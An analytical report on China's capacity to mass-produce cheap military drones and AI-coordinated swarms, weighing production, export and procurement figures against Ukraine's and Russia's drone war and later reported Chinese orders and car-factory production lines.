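# China's cheap-drone production capacity and the lessons it draws from Ukraine's drone war

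## The January 2026 report and the background to it

China makes most of the world's small drones. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter, 2025) cites an industry association's estimate that Chinese firms hold about 90 percent of the international consumer drone market. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, both armies have flown Chinese drones, or drones with Chinese parts, in far greater numbers than in any earlier war. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), which answers to the Communist Party rather than to the state, has watched the war closely. It has not fought a major war itself since 1979. The PLA wants to use cheap drones in swarms, which are groups of aircraft that coordinate and divide up tasks without a pilot for each.

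In January 2026 Josh Chin described that effort in the Wall Street Journal. He interviewed Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's short notice of the article, *China Trains AI-Controlled Weapons With Learning From Hawks, Coyotes* (2026), carries the same headline and dates the article to 24 January. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, lists it under 26 January, when it ran on the front page in print.

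Chin relied largely on patent filings, government tenders and university research papers, according to the technology site BGR in *China Is Using Predators To Train Their New AI Weapons*. Such documents are better evidence of intentions than of weapons, because anyone can patent an idea without building it, a research paper may go no further than a simulation, and a tender is only a request. The plans CSET had collected included a ground vehicle that would blast its targets with 400 decibels of sound, according to a blogger's summary of the article, *China Perfecting AI-Driven Robots & Drones For Warfare* (2026). An ordinary sound wave in air cannot exceed about 194 decibels. Either the blogger got the number wrong or the plan asked for something impossible. The second is plausible, since Bresnick described the PLA's thinking as "can some company deliver this kind of thing".

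Chin wrote that Chinese factories can already turn out a million or more cheap drones a year, while American output is in the tens of thousands. His wording describes capacity, but retellings differ over whether the million is what the factories could make or what they do make. The blogger kept it as capacity ("can already pump out"), and BGR left the figure out. Only the Journal's own wording is first-hand. Ditter, who studied Chinese military writing for the American research organisation CNA, points out that the same hardware can do quite different jobs depending on its programming, so production data don't establish what military capabilities the PLA can field.

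Chin argued that artificial intelligence (AI) could close that gap. Drones had already become formidable weapons in Ukraine, and large numbers of cheap ones could act as decoys while the real threat took aim. China has the cheap hardware, and if AI could coordinate it, the PLA might overwhelm an enemy or put up an impenetrable defence with very few human operators. The blogger described two large obstacles: swarms still depend almost wholly on radio links between the drones, which an enemy can jam, and rules that work in theory have not yet been shown to work in realistic battle conditions. Chin called actual military use of the most advanced, self-teaching AI "still in its infancy and shrouded in secrecy".

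### Kinds of drone

Drone prices vary more than ten-thousandfold. Quadcopters, the four-rotor camera drones that film crews and estate agents buy, are near the cheap end. A soldier can usually fly one several kilometres out to watch the enemy or drop a grenade. Commercial drones of this class in Ukrainian service cost about $2,000 each in late 2023, according to *Pentagon plans a drone army to counter China’s market dominance* (2023), a notice from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London. American-made military quadcopters can cost over $15,000, at least three times the price of a comparable Chinese one, according to a later Journal report summarised in Inbox.lv's *China Catastrophically Outpaced the U.S. in the Drone War*.

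An FPV (first-person-view) drone is usually a stripped-down quadcopter carrying explosives, which a pilot wearing video goggles steers into the target. Simple ones cost a few hundred dollars. William Thibeau, a former US Army Ranger, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that small attack drones let soldiers destroy a tank from 20 kilometres away, whereas troops had been used to threats from 2.5 kilometres. Twenty kilometres is a long flight for a simple model, but these drones do let soldiers attack from much farther away than before.

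The long-range one-way attack drone is a small aeroplane that flies to a set of coordinates and explodes there, which makes it closer to a slow, cheap cruise missile. The best-known is the Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia now builds for itself. It can fly more than 1,000 kilometres and costs tens of thousands of dollars by most estimates. A new American long-range model costs $35,000, according to the blogger's summary of Chin. The term "one-way attack drone" can also cover FPV drones, which don't come back either. The Pentagon used it for small drones when it asked industry for more than 300,000 of them, at a unit price falling from $5,000 to about $2,300. Small Wars Journal's *War Department Asks Industry to Make More Than 300K Drones, Quickly, Cheaply* (2025) describes that programme.

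Large reconnaissance and strike drones, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper and MQ-4C Triton, can stay airborne for a day or longer and cross whole regions, but they cost tens of millions of dollars or more each, so nobody can afford to lose many. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the Taipei Times (2024) that the cheap drones in Ukraine were by contrast "being used like munitions". Armed forces call such drones "attritable", meaning cheap enough that the owner expects and accepts heavy losses.

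### What makes a swarm

If a drone in a swarm is shot down, the others detect the loss and reassign its target among themselves. Drones attacking in large numbers are not necessarily a swarm. Axios' *Pentagon stares down "drone swarm" threat* (2024) described the lethal drones then in use around the world as largely point-and-shoot weapons, each remotely controlled by an individual fighter. If fifty pilots fly fifty FPV drones at a column of vehicles and the defenders shoot one down, its target survives unless another pilot notices. Fifty Shaheds on routes fixed before launch could not reassign the target either.

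That takes several kinds of software at once. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a Washington research group, separates two layers. AI handles communication between drones, chooses targets and divides up tasks. Machine learning does narrower jobs, such as recognising an image, locking on to it or avoiding a collision with another drone. Wang Yingxun, director of the Chinese Society of Aeronautics and Astronautics, makes a similar distinction in a passage that Ditter cites. He says that a single drone follows a fixed script, while coordinating a swarm takes far more complex algorithms.

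In 2022 a paper in a Chinese ordnance journal cited simulations from the US Naval Postgraduate School in which eight drones attacked a destroyer with the Aegis defence system, and an average of 2.8 got through. The paper concluded that swarms can attack surface ships. But the figure by itself demonstrates saturation, which means sending more targets at once than a defence can engage. Drones can do that through numbers alone, without exchanging any data.

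China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), the state firm that ran some of the country's early swarm tests, published an article on drone swarms in September 2026. According to *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, CETC warned that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat. It would instead judge a swarm by qualities such as survivability, awareness of its surroundings, and planning and decision-making. The warning carries some weight because CETC has an interest in promoting swarms.

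It is less clear how near such systems are. In The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, Pettyjohn described drones that coordinate their behaviour "without any human involved". Another expert quoted there thought true swarms "probably a bridge too far today" for complex operations, where an enemy is jamming signals or firing lasers and microwaves and the drones meet situations their programmers didn't foresee. Both expected progress. The Hoover Institution's *The Arsenal of Democracy* adds that swarms may have serious trouble scaling up and will stay more vulnerable to counter-drone weapons than individual drones.

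### The PLA's vocabulary

Two terms recur in Chinese writing on this subject. The first is "intelligentization", the PLA's word for building AI into weapons, command and logistics. PLA theorists hold that each era has a dominant "form of war" defined by its main technology. Mechanized war came first, followed by "informatized" war, which depends on networks and information, and now intelligent war. According to Ditter, PLA analysts have decided that the third era has begun, though they still argue over which weapons and doctrine will win in it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) lists AI, robotics, automation and big data as the technologies the PLA means to integrate. China's five-year plan of March 2021 called for "intelligentized weapons and equipment", which a Party news service explained as uncrewed platforms, swarms and the systems to control them.

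The second term is "military-civil fusion", which Task & Purpose explains as the idea that civilian technology and industry should feed military modernization. FDD describes Beijing directing civilian companies, capital and workers towards that end. The policy is still incomplete. In July 2024 the Party leadership was still trying to spur fusion through reforms to defence science and industry, according to the US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025). But fusion is the reason a factory that makes camera drones for hobbyists is relevant to the PLA. It also helps outside analysts, because civilian firms and institutes publish more than armies do. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) calls their data a "treasure trove" for assessing China's future military technology.

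### The drone war from 2022 to 2026

In the first year of the war, Ukrainians improvised by hanging grenades from commercial quadcopters and dropping them on trenches and vehicles. Russia began sending Shahed drones against Ukrainian cities in the autumn of 2022. By late 2023, Ukraine was using up 10,000 drones a month, by RUSI's estimate, and Russian jamming was a constant threat to them.

Mass production and a search for ways around jamming followed. By August 2024 Ukrainian companies were building one million FPV drones a year, according to Defense One's *Wartime need for drones would outstrip US production* (2024). An essay in Lawfare argues that small drones carrying roughly a grenade's worth of explosive had by then taken over much of the work of field artillery. To get around jamming, both sides had been working since at least mid-2023 on machine vision, which lets a drone recognise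 its target and rely less on the pilot's radio link. From 2024 both also flew drones steered through a thin fibre-optic cable, which unspools in flight and is immune to jamming.

Drone numbers rose again in 2025. By August Russia was launching some 4,000 Shahed-type drones a month. Ukraine made more than 4 million drones of all kinds that year, according to the Washington Examiner's *America should work fast and establish drone dominance*, up from a little over 1.5 million the year before (tallies vary with what they include). In June Ukraine struck five Russian air bases with small drones in a single operation. Russia fielded the V2U, which the drone news site DroneXL (2025) describes as flying more than 50 kilometres and diving on a target with about 3 kilograms of explosive, apparently with no active human link. Because missiles cost much more than the drones they shoot down, Ukraine turned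 to interceptor drones, and by January 2026 it was making about 1,500 of them a day.

Drone swarms came late to the war in Ukraine and were small. Ukrainian units began using groups of drones with AI software from a local company, Swarmer, but in early versions the drones sent one another so much data that they overloaded their networks. Human operators still had to authorise any attack, according to Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*. In *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, Kryzhanivska (2026) interviewed Swarmer in the spring of 2026 and found clear progress, but nobody was willing to predict when the full shift would come. By September the war had paused at least briefly, with Russia agreeing to a temporary ceasefire for a visit by American envoys. One account of that month was headlined *Race to build drone swarms could decide Ukraine, says Petraeus*,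 referring to David Petraeus, the retired American general.

### Changed plans or confirmed ones

China's interest in drone swarms predates Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017) described the PLA's pursuit of military AI more than four years before the invasion, and in April 2020 Kania reported significant Chinese investment in swarming. A Chinese report from 2020 mentions CETC's test of a truck that could launch 48 fixed-wing drones. The five-year plan dates from March 2021, and that May state television showed a launcher for up to 200 drones. Also in 2021, a journal of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology called for faster work on swarms, citing the "realistic threat" from American progress. By then Chinese analysts could also study the 2020 fighting between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh, and they credited Azerbaijan's drones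 with deciding it.

Ditter finds that Chinese writing on swarms was mainly theoretical before 2022, and that the war in Ukraine gave it cases to study. A 2023 article in the journal of China's defence-industry regulator listed the weaknesses that the war had exposed in drones, then urged regular drills in drone attack and defence and more research on electronic countermeasures. McCauley's *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* reports that by March 2026 theorists in the PLA's own newspaper were arguing for "winning by quantity" with swarms, which sounds much like the drone war in Ukraine. The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war's latest drone tactics?* (2026) judges China's study of the war to be the most systematic of any outside power, though limited because China is not fighting in it.

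China's attention to the war does not prove that the war influenced its plans. Several Chinese authors whom Ditter surveys concluded from the war that swarms beat single drones, although nearly all the drones over Ukraine at the time had a pilot each or flew a fixed route. They may well have believed this beforehand. The war may have changed what China plans to build and how it means to fight, or it may have confirmed plans that the PLA had already made. If it changed them, there should be something that is missing from the tests and writings of 2020 and 2021, appears after February 2022, and is traced by Chinese planners to a particular event in Ukraine.

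## What the figure of one million drones a year counts

Capacity is what factories could make in a year, output is what they do make, and a stockpile is what an army holds ready for use. Chin's million was a figure for capacity. The three are easy to confuse. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year and aims for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). TechRadar described this as manufacturing capacity, though it quoted him as saying "We make 10 million". The difference matters because factories stand idle when money or parts run out. Orders are also a separate measure, since a buyer may order drones long before anyone builds them. One Chinese company has reported an order for almost a million attack drones, according to DroneXL.

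It also matters what counts as a cheap drone, because China makes vastly more camera quadcopters than armed aircraft.

### China's civilian output

A million a year would be far too low a count of civilian drones. *中国无人驾驶航空器贸易月度监测报告* (2025), a monthly trade report by a university laboratory in Beijing (对外经济贸易大学数字经济实验室), compiles Chinese customs data. China exported 3.289 million drones for $2.117 billion in the first nine months of 2025, or about a million every twelve weeks.

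China imported and exported a combined 5.277 million drones in 2025, according to an official of the World UAV Federation, an industry body, cited in *世界無人機聯合會：2026年是全球低空經濟規模化落地的關鍵年* (2026), a report from Russia's state-owned Sputnik agency (俄羅斯衛星通訊社). Imports were about 5 percent of the trade in the first nine months, so exports for the year probably came to around 5 million. In the first half of 2026, exports rose 26 percent to 2.42 million, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese drone exports take off in Southeast Asia, other emerging markets*, even though the United States had restricted sales of new foreign-made drones in December 2025 and its purchases from China had fallen by almost half.

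Chinese buyers purchase many more drones. The civil aviation authority had nearly 3.29 million on its register at the end of 2025, about 1.1 million (51 percent) more than a year earlier, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China's Registered UAVs Jump 51 Pct in 2025* (2026). This total is close to the nine-month export figure only by coincidence. The industry ministry's count was higher, at more than 5.29 million units from 1,081 companies, according to Xinhua's *China's low-altitude equipment sector grows fast during 2021-2025* (2026). The ministry seems to count drones reported by manufacturers, while the aviation authority seems to count those declared by owners.

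Adding the growth of the aviation register to exports gives a crude estimate of roughly 6 million civilian drones for 2025. It is crude because some owners may have registered drones they bought earlier. The estimate is at least plausible given the last comparable official figure, from a deputy industry minister, of more than 3.17 million civilian drones delivered in 2023.

Farm drones make up a small part of this. China had more than 300,000 of them in October 2026, according to the state broadcaster CCTV's *我国农用无人机保有量超30万架 居全球首位* (2026), a figure repeated in English by Global Times' *China’s agricultural drone fleet exceeds 300,000 units, ranking first in the world* (2026). Farmers built up that fleet over several years, so it can't be compared directly with a million drones a year. The count also looks conservative. A year earlier, DJI, the Shenzhen company that leads the world drone market,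 had already claimed more than 320,000 farm drones in operation in China and over 200,000 shipped worldwide in 2025, according to Xinhua's *DJI Agriculture reports strong 2025 performance* (2025). But farm drones are big. Farmers near Taizhou, on the east coast, use them to carry crates of oranges down hillsides, and a drone that can do that could also carry a heavy bomb.

Estimates of the market share held by DJI and other Chinese makers depend on how the market is defined. The Daily Caller News Foundation, citing Forbes, gives DJI 70 percent of the world's commercial drone market. The World UAV Federation gives all Chinese makers together 74 percent of the consumer market, well below the 90 percent that Ditter cites. Counting sales by value would give different shares from counting them by number, and some writers use "commercial" for any drone that isn't military. On any of these figures,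 Chinese companies sell most of the world's small drones.

Defense-Aerospace's *China’s Expanding Drone Arsenal Reveals Strength of Civil-Military Integration* estimates that China makes at most about 20,000 military-grade drones of all classes a year. About a third are cheap loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving on a target. The estimate is based on public tenders and satellite images of industrial zones, which would probably miss small workshops assembling FPV drones. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, one million would far overstate China's current output of military drones.

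The figure of one million is best read as the number of cheap drones China could build for war each year, largely in factories that now make something else. If so, it is probably too low, since it is about a sixth of estimated civilian output. It does not show how many drones the PLA has in storage, a number the PLA does not publish.

### Why Chinese drones are cheap

China's exported drones were worth about $644 each in the first nine months of 2025, an average that covers both palm-sized camera drones and farm drones costing thousands of dollars. An FPV drone is simpler than either. It has roughly ten parts, according to *Factories First* (Feldmann and Keselman, 2025), an essay by a manufacturing entrepreneur and an MIT lecturer who has long served as a US Air Force officer. Most of those parts are similar to those in phones, power tools or electric cars, so drone makers can buy from the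 enormous industries that already supply those products.

A quadcopter has four brushless motors. In each, current in fixed copper windings spins a ring of magnets attached to the propeller. The magnets are an alloy of neodymium, iron and boron, which gives a strong field for little weight. Each small motor needs 5 to 15 grams of them, and China makes about 90 percent of the world's supply, according to *The Drone Supply Chain War*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Other countries let the finishing work move to China two decades ago because it was dirty and needed a lot of capital. A million quadcopters would need only 20 to 60 tonnes of magnets, while one plant under construction in North Carolina is meant to make 10,000 tonnes a year.

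Feldmann and Keselman think American firms could make a motor for about $30, given investment and a guaranteed buyer. The four motors in a simple FPV drone would then cost about $120, a large share of the drone's price.

**Batteries.** A billion drones would need 0.25 terawatt-hours of batteries, or 250 watt-hours each, according to the same essay. At that rate, a million drones need about as much battery capacity as 4,000 electric cars, a tiny share of what China's cell makers produce. CSIS reports that China also processes about two-thirds of the world's lithium and more than 70 percent of the graphite used in battery anodes, so a rival that builds a cell factory may still have to buy the materials from China.

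**Flight controllers and cameras.** The flight controller is a small circuit board with motion sensors. It compares the drone's tilt with the tilt the pilot has commanded and corrects the speed of each motor hundreds of times a second. The United States once made 30 percent of the world's circuit boards and now makes about 4 percent. Chinese suppliers sell a suitable camera for under $10, even for a single unit.

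Guangdong, the province around Shenzhen, accounted for 94 percent of China's drone exports by value in the first nine months of 2025. It makes 90 percent of the country's drones and has about 15,000 related companies, including over 2,000 aircraft makers, according to *智造对话|低空经济如何赋能广东“制造强省”建设* (吴, 2026), an article in a Guangdong business newspaper. A designer there who needs a slightly different motor can often get it made in the same city, and competition among suppliers keeps the price down.

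A $10 camera is cheap mainly because phone and car makers buy so many of them, though state subsidies may well have helped. Bret Boyd, an American who runs the logistics firm Sustainment, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that China won the market by directly subsidising drone manufacturers.

### Production in Ukraine, Russia and the United States

Chin compared China's million drones with American output, but the figure looks smaller beside Ukraine's output, which rose from 800,000 drones in 2023 to 4 million or more in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). Ukraine has since exceeded the plan in that title. Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimated in November that Ukraine would make 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026, not counting bombers, fixed-wing aircraft and interceptors, according to the Ukrainian news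 agency РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*. His estimate fits Zelensky's figure of 10 million for all types.

Some of the growth figures are less reliable than they look. In October Ukraine's defence ministry announced that its procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports the announcement, but its title overstates the rise, which was almost 270 percent, and refers to production when the ministry was counting deliveries to one agency.

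The public estimates of Russian drone production come from Ukraine. Its General Staff expects Russia to make more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026, some 3 million more than the year before, which implies a little over 4 million in 2025. Ukrainian intelligence puts Russia's 2026 plan at 7.3 million. *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026) reports a much smaller Russian order, for just over 100,000 drones this year, which Ukrainian intelligence calls a bet on exhausting Ukraine's air defences. These must be mainly long-range attack drones. Ukraine makes about 300 long-range drones a day, or 110,000 a year, and wants to reach 1,000 a day, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). One Shahed costs about as much as a hundred simple FPV drones, so a national total that counts both together is a poor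 measure of striking power.

The United States makes about 100,000 combat drones a year, according to a Bloomberg figure cited by Euromaidan Press. *Every Drone-Producing Nation Needs China*, an article on the Pakistani defence site Quwa, reports that Army Secretary Dan Driscoll set a target of at least a million within two to three years. The more ambitious goal of a million every year comes from Vulcan Elements, which will supply magnets for SkyFoundry, the army's drone-building programme. Antipov (2026) notes in *США хотят миллион военных дронов в год, но на пути встал Китай*, an article on a Russian technology site, that in autumn 2025 the army was talking of 10,000 drones a month.

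The army's motor line is far too small for the larger goal. It opened in Pennsylvania in June 2026 and can make up to 500,000 motors a year, enough for 125,000 quadcopters, which is almost exactly the older target. A million quadcopters would need 4 million motors, or the output of eight such lines, and magnets for all of them. Vulcan is building the North Carolina plant to supply those magnets and says its supply chain does not depend on China, but Antipov found no independent confirmation and no published figure for how many magnets it will deliver. In November the Pentagon was also talking to General Motors and Ford about mass-producing drones, but no carmaker had signed an agreement, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Scholar Says Pentagon Talks With Automakers Expose Structural Strain* (2026).

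| Country | Drones | What the number counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 million or more a year | Capacity, cheap drones | Chin |
| China | 3.289 million, January to September 2025 | Exports | 对外经济贸易大学数字经济实验室 |
| Ukraine | At least 4 million in 2025 | Output, all types | Euromaidan Press |
| Ukraine | 8 to 9 million in 2026 | Estimated output, FPV only | РБК-Україна |
| Russia | 7.3 million in 2026 | Planned output, FPV only | РБК-Україна |
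| United States | About 100,000 a year | Output, combat drones | Euromaidan Press |
| United States | 1 million in two to three years | Target for purchases | Quwa |

Ukraine has a far smaller economy than China and has been under bombardment for nearly five years, yet it makes several times China's million drones a year, many of them with Chinese parts. China supplies those parts, so it could probably assemble as many drones itself. This is another reason to treat "a million or more" as a minimum.

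### How long a million drones would last

Ukraine uses 9,000 FPV drones a day, and Ukraine and Russia together use about seven million a year, according to Quwa. A million drones would last 111 days at Ukraine's rate and 52 days at the combined rate of about 19,200 a day.

Both rates are second-hand, but official figures for 2025 come close to them. In December 2025 Ukraine's defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, said the armed forces would receive three million FPV drones by the end of the year, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones*. That is about 8,200 a day, and at that rate a million would last 122 days. His figure is for deliveries rather than use, but an army that is always short of drones probably keeps few in reserve. Adding the 4 million or so that Russia seems to have made gives about seven million for both sides.

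The same rates are badly out of date for 2026. If Ukraine uses the 8 to 9 million FPV drones that Firsov expects it to make, it will use 22,000 to 25,000 a day, and a million would last about six weeks. Russia's production plan amounts to 20,000 a day. If Russia meets its plan and both sides use everything they make, a million drones would last the two armies together 22 to 24 days.

Most of those drones hit nothing. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 819,737 successful, video-confirmed strikes by FPV and bomber drones in 2025, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores*. That is one strike for every 3.7 of the three million FPV drones delivered. At that rate, a million drones would make about 270,000 strikes. The real rate for FPV drones could be lower, because reusable bombers made some of the strikes, or higher if many hits went unfilmed.

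Factories that could make only a million drones a year could replace about 2,700 a day, a third of the rate at which Ukraine received them in 2025. That would not be much for a long land war. It might matter more in a short campaign, but the stockpile on the first day would then matter more than annual production.

### From camera drone to weapon

To be used as a weapon, a camera drone needs an explosive charge, a detonator and a safety device that prevents it from exploding while being handled. Drone factories don't make these parts, so the output of ammunition plants also limits the number of armed drones. Russia's plan for 2026 includes 7.3 million FPV drones and 7.8 million warheads for drones of various types. At a kilogram of explosive each, a million warheads would require 1,000 tonnes.

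Most camera drones transmit on public frequencies, close to those of home Wi-Fi, which makes them easy to find and jam. A military drone needs an encrypted link that can change frequency, and some defence against false satellite signals. Chinese companies already advertise such equipment. Hosford, writing for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, describes products shown at Chinese trade exhibitions, including a data link with a range of 100 kilometres and a coating that absorbs radar. Xuzhou Shuotai Technology offers a vision module that recognises targets and fits on an FPV drone. These products, which few hobbyists need, show that Chinese firms can make the equipment needed to turn a camera drone into a weapon, though it is hard to tell from trade-fair displays how many they could make or how well the products work under jamming.

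China would also need pilots. Nie Pengcheng, a researcher at Zhejiang University, told CCTV News that a shortage of trained operators was one of the two main things holding back farm drones, even though a course costs only about 3,000 yuan ($450). Even trained farm pilots would need retraining, because spraying drones mostly follow programmed routes, while an FPV pilot steers by hand at a target that may be moving. Owning a drone doesn't make someone a practised flyer either. China's registered drones flew 45.3 million hours in 2025, an average of less than 14 hours each. Swarm software would help most with the need for pilots, because it would let one operator direct many drones.

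Drones are hard to stockpile because lithium batteries lose capacity on the shelf, and a radio that gets through today's jamming may be useless against next year's. If an army bought a million drones in peacetime, they could be outdated by the time it needed them. It therefore has good reason to pay for production capacity and hold a smaller stock, provided that the factories can switch over before the stock runs out.

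How fast they could switch is disputed. Feldmann and Keselman think Chinese civilian manufacturers could retool in under a year and then make a billion armed drones annually, a thousand times Chin's figure. They calculate that this would take less than 1 percent of China's assembly capacity and less than 5 percent of its battery output. Some of their calculations are doubtful. Their figure of 0.25 terawatt-hours for the batteries is less than 5 percent of China's output only if China makes more than 5 terawatt-hours a year, well above what the whole world made in 2025. They also equate a billion drones, at ten parts each, with about 1 percent of American car assembly, but by their own count of 300 billion car parts a year, the share is over 3 percent.

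These slips hardly matter at one million drones, or even ten million. More importantly, the paper's cost estimate covers the frame, motors, battery, boards and camera but omits the warhead. The paper also argues for a $25–30 billion American drone purchase, and an enormous Chinese threat would strengthen that case.

Singer and Van Oudenaren (2025), in *China's Burgeoning Drone Arsenal Shows Power of Civil-Military Fusion*, make the more modest claim that China's manufacturing capacity would be "a huge advantage" if a war over Taiwan dragged on. A long war would give the factories time to switch production.

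Of the Chinese weaknesses that sceptics can point to, only security holes in the software of civilian ground stations are an obvious problem for a cheap quadcopter. Defense-Aerospace lists these holes alongside AI chips two generations behind the West's and imported heat-resistant alloys, which go into jet engines. 赛迪研究院, a Chinese state research institute, complains in *我国低空装备产业发展现状与趋势展望* (2025) that others control core technologies, but it was mainly studying larger drones and air taxis.

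Ukraine's own shift to mass drone production is better evidence. Its drone makers lost more than 2 billion hryvnias in the first year of the invasion, partly because they had to reorganise in wartime and had never built drones on a large scale, according to OSW (2025), a research institute in Warsaw. They were profitable in 2023, and by 2024 they were building drones at a rate of more than a million a year. The change took about two years, and ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones* credits battlefield pressure with driving it. China would start with the parts industry that Ukraine lacked, and could probably build a million airframes within months. Warheads and pilots would take longer. In peacetime, China also could not easily reproduce the stream of complaints from soldiers whose drones had just failed, which taught Ukrainian manufacturers what to change.

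## Military orders and factory lines for attack drones

### The Poly Technologies order

The largest publicly reported Chinese order for attack drones is known only from a conversation between a representative of Poly Technologies and the military news site Defence Blog. The representative said the company had "an order for almost a million drones for our government" and was turning other customers away. Defence Blog's *China places massive order for kamikaze drones* describes an order for light one-way attack drones to be delivered by 2026. The article doesn't identify the representative, the drone model or the part of the government that placed the order.

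There are reasons to be wary of this claim. Poly Technologies is best known as a state-owned arms trader that mostly sells weapons made by other Chinese companies, so it is odd that one order would use up its production capacity. A sales representative also has an interest in making the company sound busy. China treats military procurement as secret, so it is surprising that an employee would tell a foreign journalist about a real order of this size, though secrecy would also explain why nobody has confirmed it.

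Nobody appears to have denied the reported order either, or reported a delivery, although 2026 is nearly over. DroneXL has repeated the figure, but that isn't independent confirmation. Deliveries on this scale ought to leave some trace. Even over two years, Poly would have to supply about 500,000 drones a year, 25 times Defense-Aerospace's upper estimate for all of China's military drone production. That estimate could easily leave out small workshops, but a gap this large would be strange.

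The number is not absurd. Pakistan has ordered 100,000 FPV drones from the Turkish company Pasifik Teknoloji, according to Militarnyi's *Turkey to Supply Pakistan With 100,000 MERKÜT FPV Drones and Localize Production* (2026), and the PLA is a much richer buyer. The Pakistani order, however, has a named seller and model.

Price gives another way to test the claim. A million drones would cost $1 billion at $1,000 each, somewhat more than the price of a simple FPV drone, and $15 billion at $15,000 each, which is still cheap for a long-range attack drone. Ditter cites a financial report on Aerospace Rainbow, a Chinese maker of large military drones, which put China's whole military drone market at 6 billion yuan ($840 million) in 2023 and expected it to pass 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) a year by the end of 2025. At that 2025 rate, $15 billion would equal more than ten years of spending. Even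 $1 billion would take most of one year's spending, and the PLA also buys large drones that cost millions of dollars each. If deliveries ran over two years and Poly got a third of the market, the PLA could pay about $930 per drone.

This test is rough because the market estimate assumes that China spends the same share of its defence budget on military drones as the United States, about 0.4 percent, instead of counting Chinese purchases. The United States was then buying few cheap attack drones, so the estimate would have missed a Chinese decision to buy them in Ukrainian quantities. China could afford to spend $15 billion on disposable drones, but that one order would take 6 percent of its official 2025 defence budget of about $245 billion.

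If the order is real, it is probably for FPV drones or small fixed-wing models costing up to perhaps $2,000 each. Copies of the Shahed would be far too expensive. Defence Blog reports that many analysts connect the order with a possible war over Taiwan. Drones this cheap generally fly a few tens of kilometres at most and could not cross the Taiwan Strait, so Chinese forces would have to carry them over or launch them from ships.

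A confirmed order would be good evidence that the war in Ukraine changed China's plans. The Chinese tests of 2020 and 2021 used launchers that released dozens or hundreds of coordinated drones, and buying a million small attack drones looks much more like what Ukraine and Russia do. But the representative gave no reason for the order in the remarks that Defence Blog published. The connection with Ukraine is Defence Blog's own, and it cites no Chinese planner who makes the same connection.

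### Drones from car-factory lines

Chinese officials and companies have been more open about their production methods. Huang Jun, who runs the industry commission in Liangping, a district of Chongqing in south-western China, said "we are using automobile assembly lines to define drone production". ChinaTechNews' *Dual-Use Sky Net* (2026) reports that Liangping wants to use Chongqing's car and motorcycle suppliers to make drones faster and more cheaply. The district also has 8,000 square kilometres of airspace for testing them. Unnamed "industry analysts" cited in the article see this as a way to mass-produce drone swarms in a major war. Huang spoke only of costs and speed, and an engineer from Rainbow at the same event discussed drones for carrying cargo in the mountains.

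The CS-200 and CS-500 are clearly meant for attack. The state aircraft group AVIC first showed these two jet-powered drones, called Yunying ("cloud shadow") in Chinese, in public on 7 December 2026 at the Zhuhai air show. An AVIC subsidiary, Chengfei Integration, plans to build them. It already makes car parts for Volvo, Toyota, Lotus and Leapmotor, according to InternetUA's *Китай хоче виробляти до 100 тисяч ударних дронів щороку завдяки автомобільним технологіям* (2026).

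The CS-200 carries up to 50 kilograms, about the weight of a basic Shahed's warhead, and the CS-500 carries up to 100. A rocket booster launches each drone, then a small turbojet takes over. Both can cruise at roughly 600 kilometres an hour, more than three times as fast as a propeller-driven Shahed. Many of the interceptor drones that Ukraine uses against Shaheds would struggle to catch them, so a defender might have to go back to firing missiles.

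AVIC wants its CS-200 drones to wear down an enemy's supply of interceptor missiles at a price China can afford. In *年产量数万架，由“孔明”指挥！* (2026), an article in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, the head of the development team says that a common interceptor costs millions of dollars and a CS-200 far less. The drones can act as decoys, jam radars, home in on radar signals or strike command posts. AVIC also advertises a command system called Kongming, which is supposed to work out tactics and coordinate the drones as a swarm. The navigation described in the article is simpler, with each drone following a planned route using satellite signals and its own motion sensors, much as a Shahed does.

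Aircraft makers usually machine many parts from solid metal, then drill holes in the skin panels and rivet them to a frame. This is slow and takes skilled workers. A car factory instead stamps each body panel in seconds by pressing a metal sheet between two shaped blocks, called dies. Robots then weld the panels together with a laser. Chengfei Integration wants to make the drone's thin-walled body the same way, with less machining, drilling and riveting.

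Dies are expensive, and each set makes only one shape, so the method is economical only in large runs. If the dies for one drone cost $5 million, they would add $500 to the cost of each drone in a run of 10,000 but only $50 in a run of 100,000. Changing the body's shape requires new dies, which would be a nuisance for Ukrainian manufacturers because they often alter their drones after complaints from the front. Software and electronics would still be easy to change.

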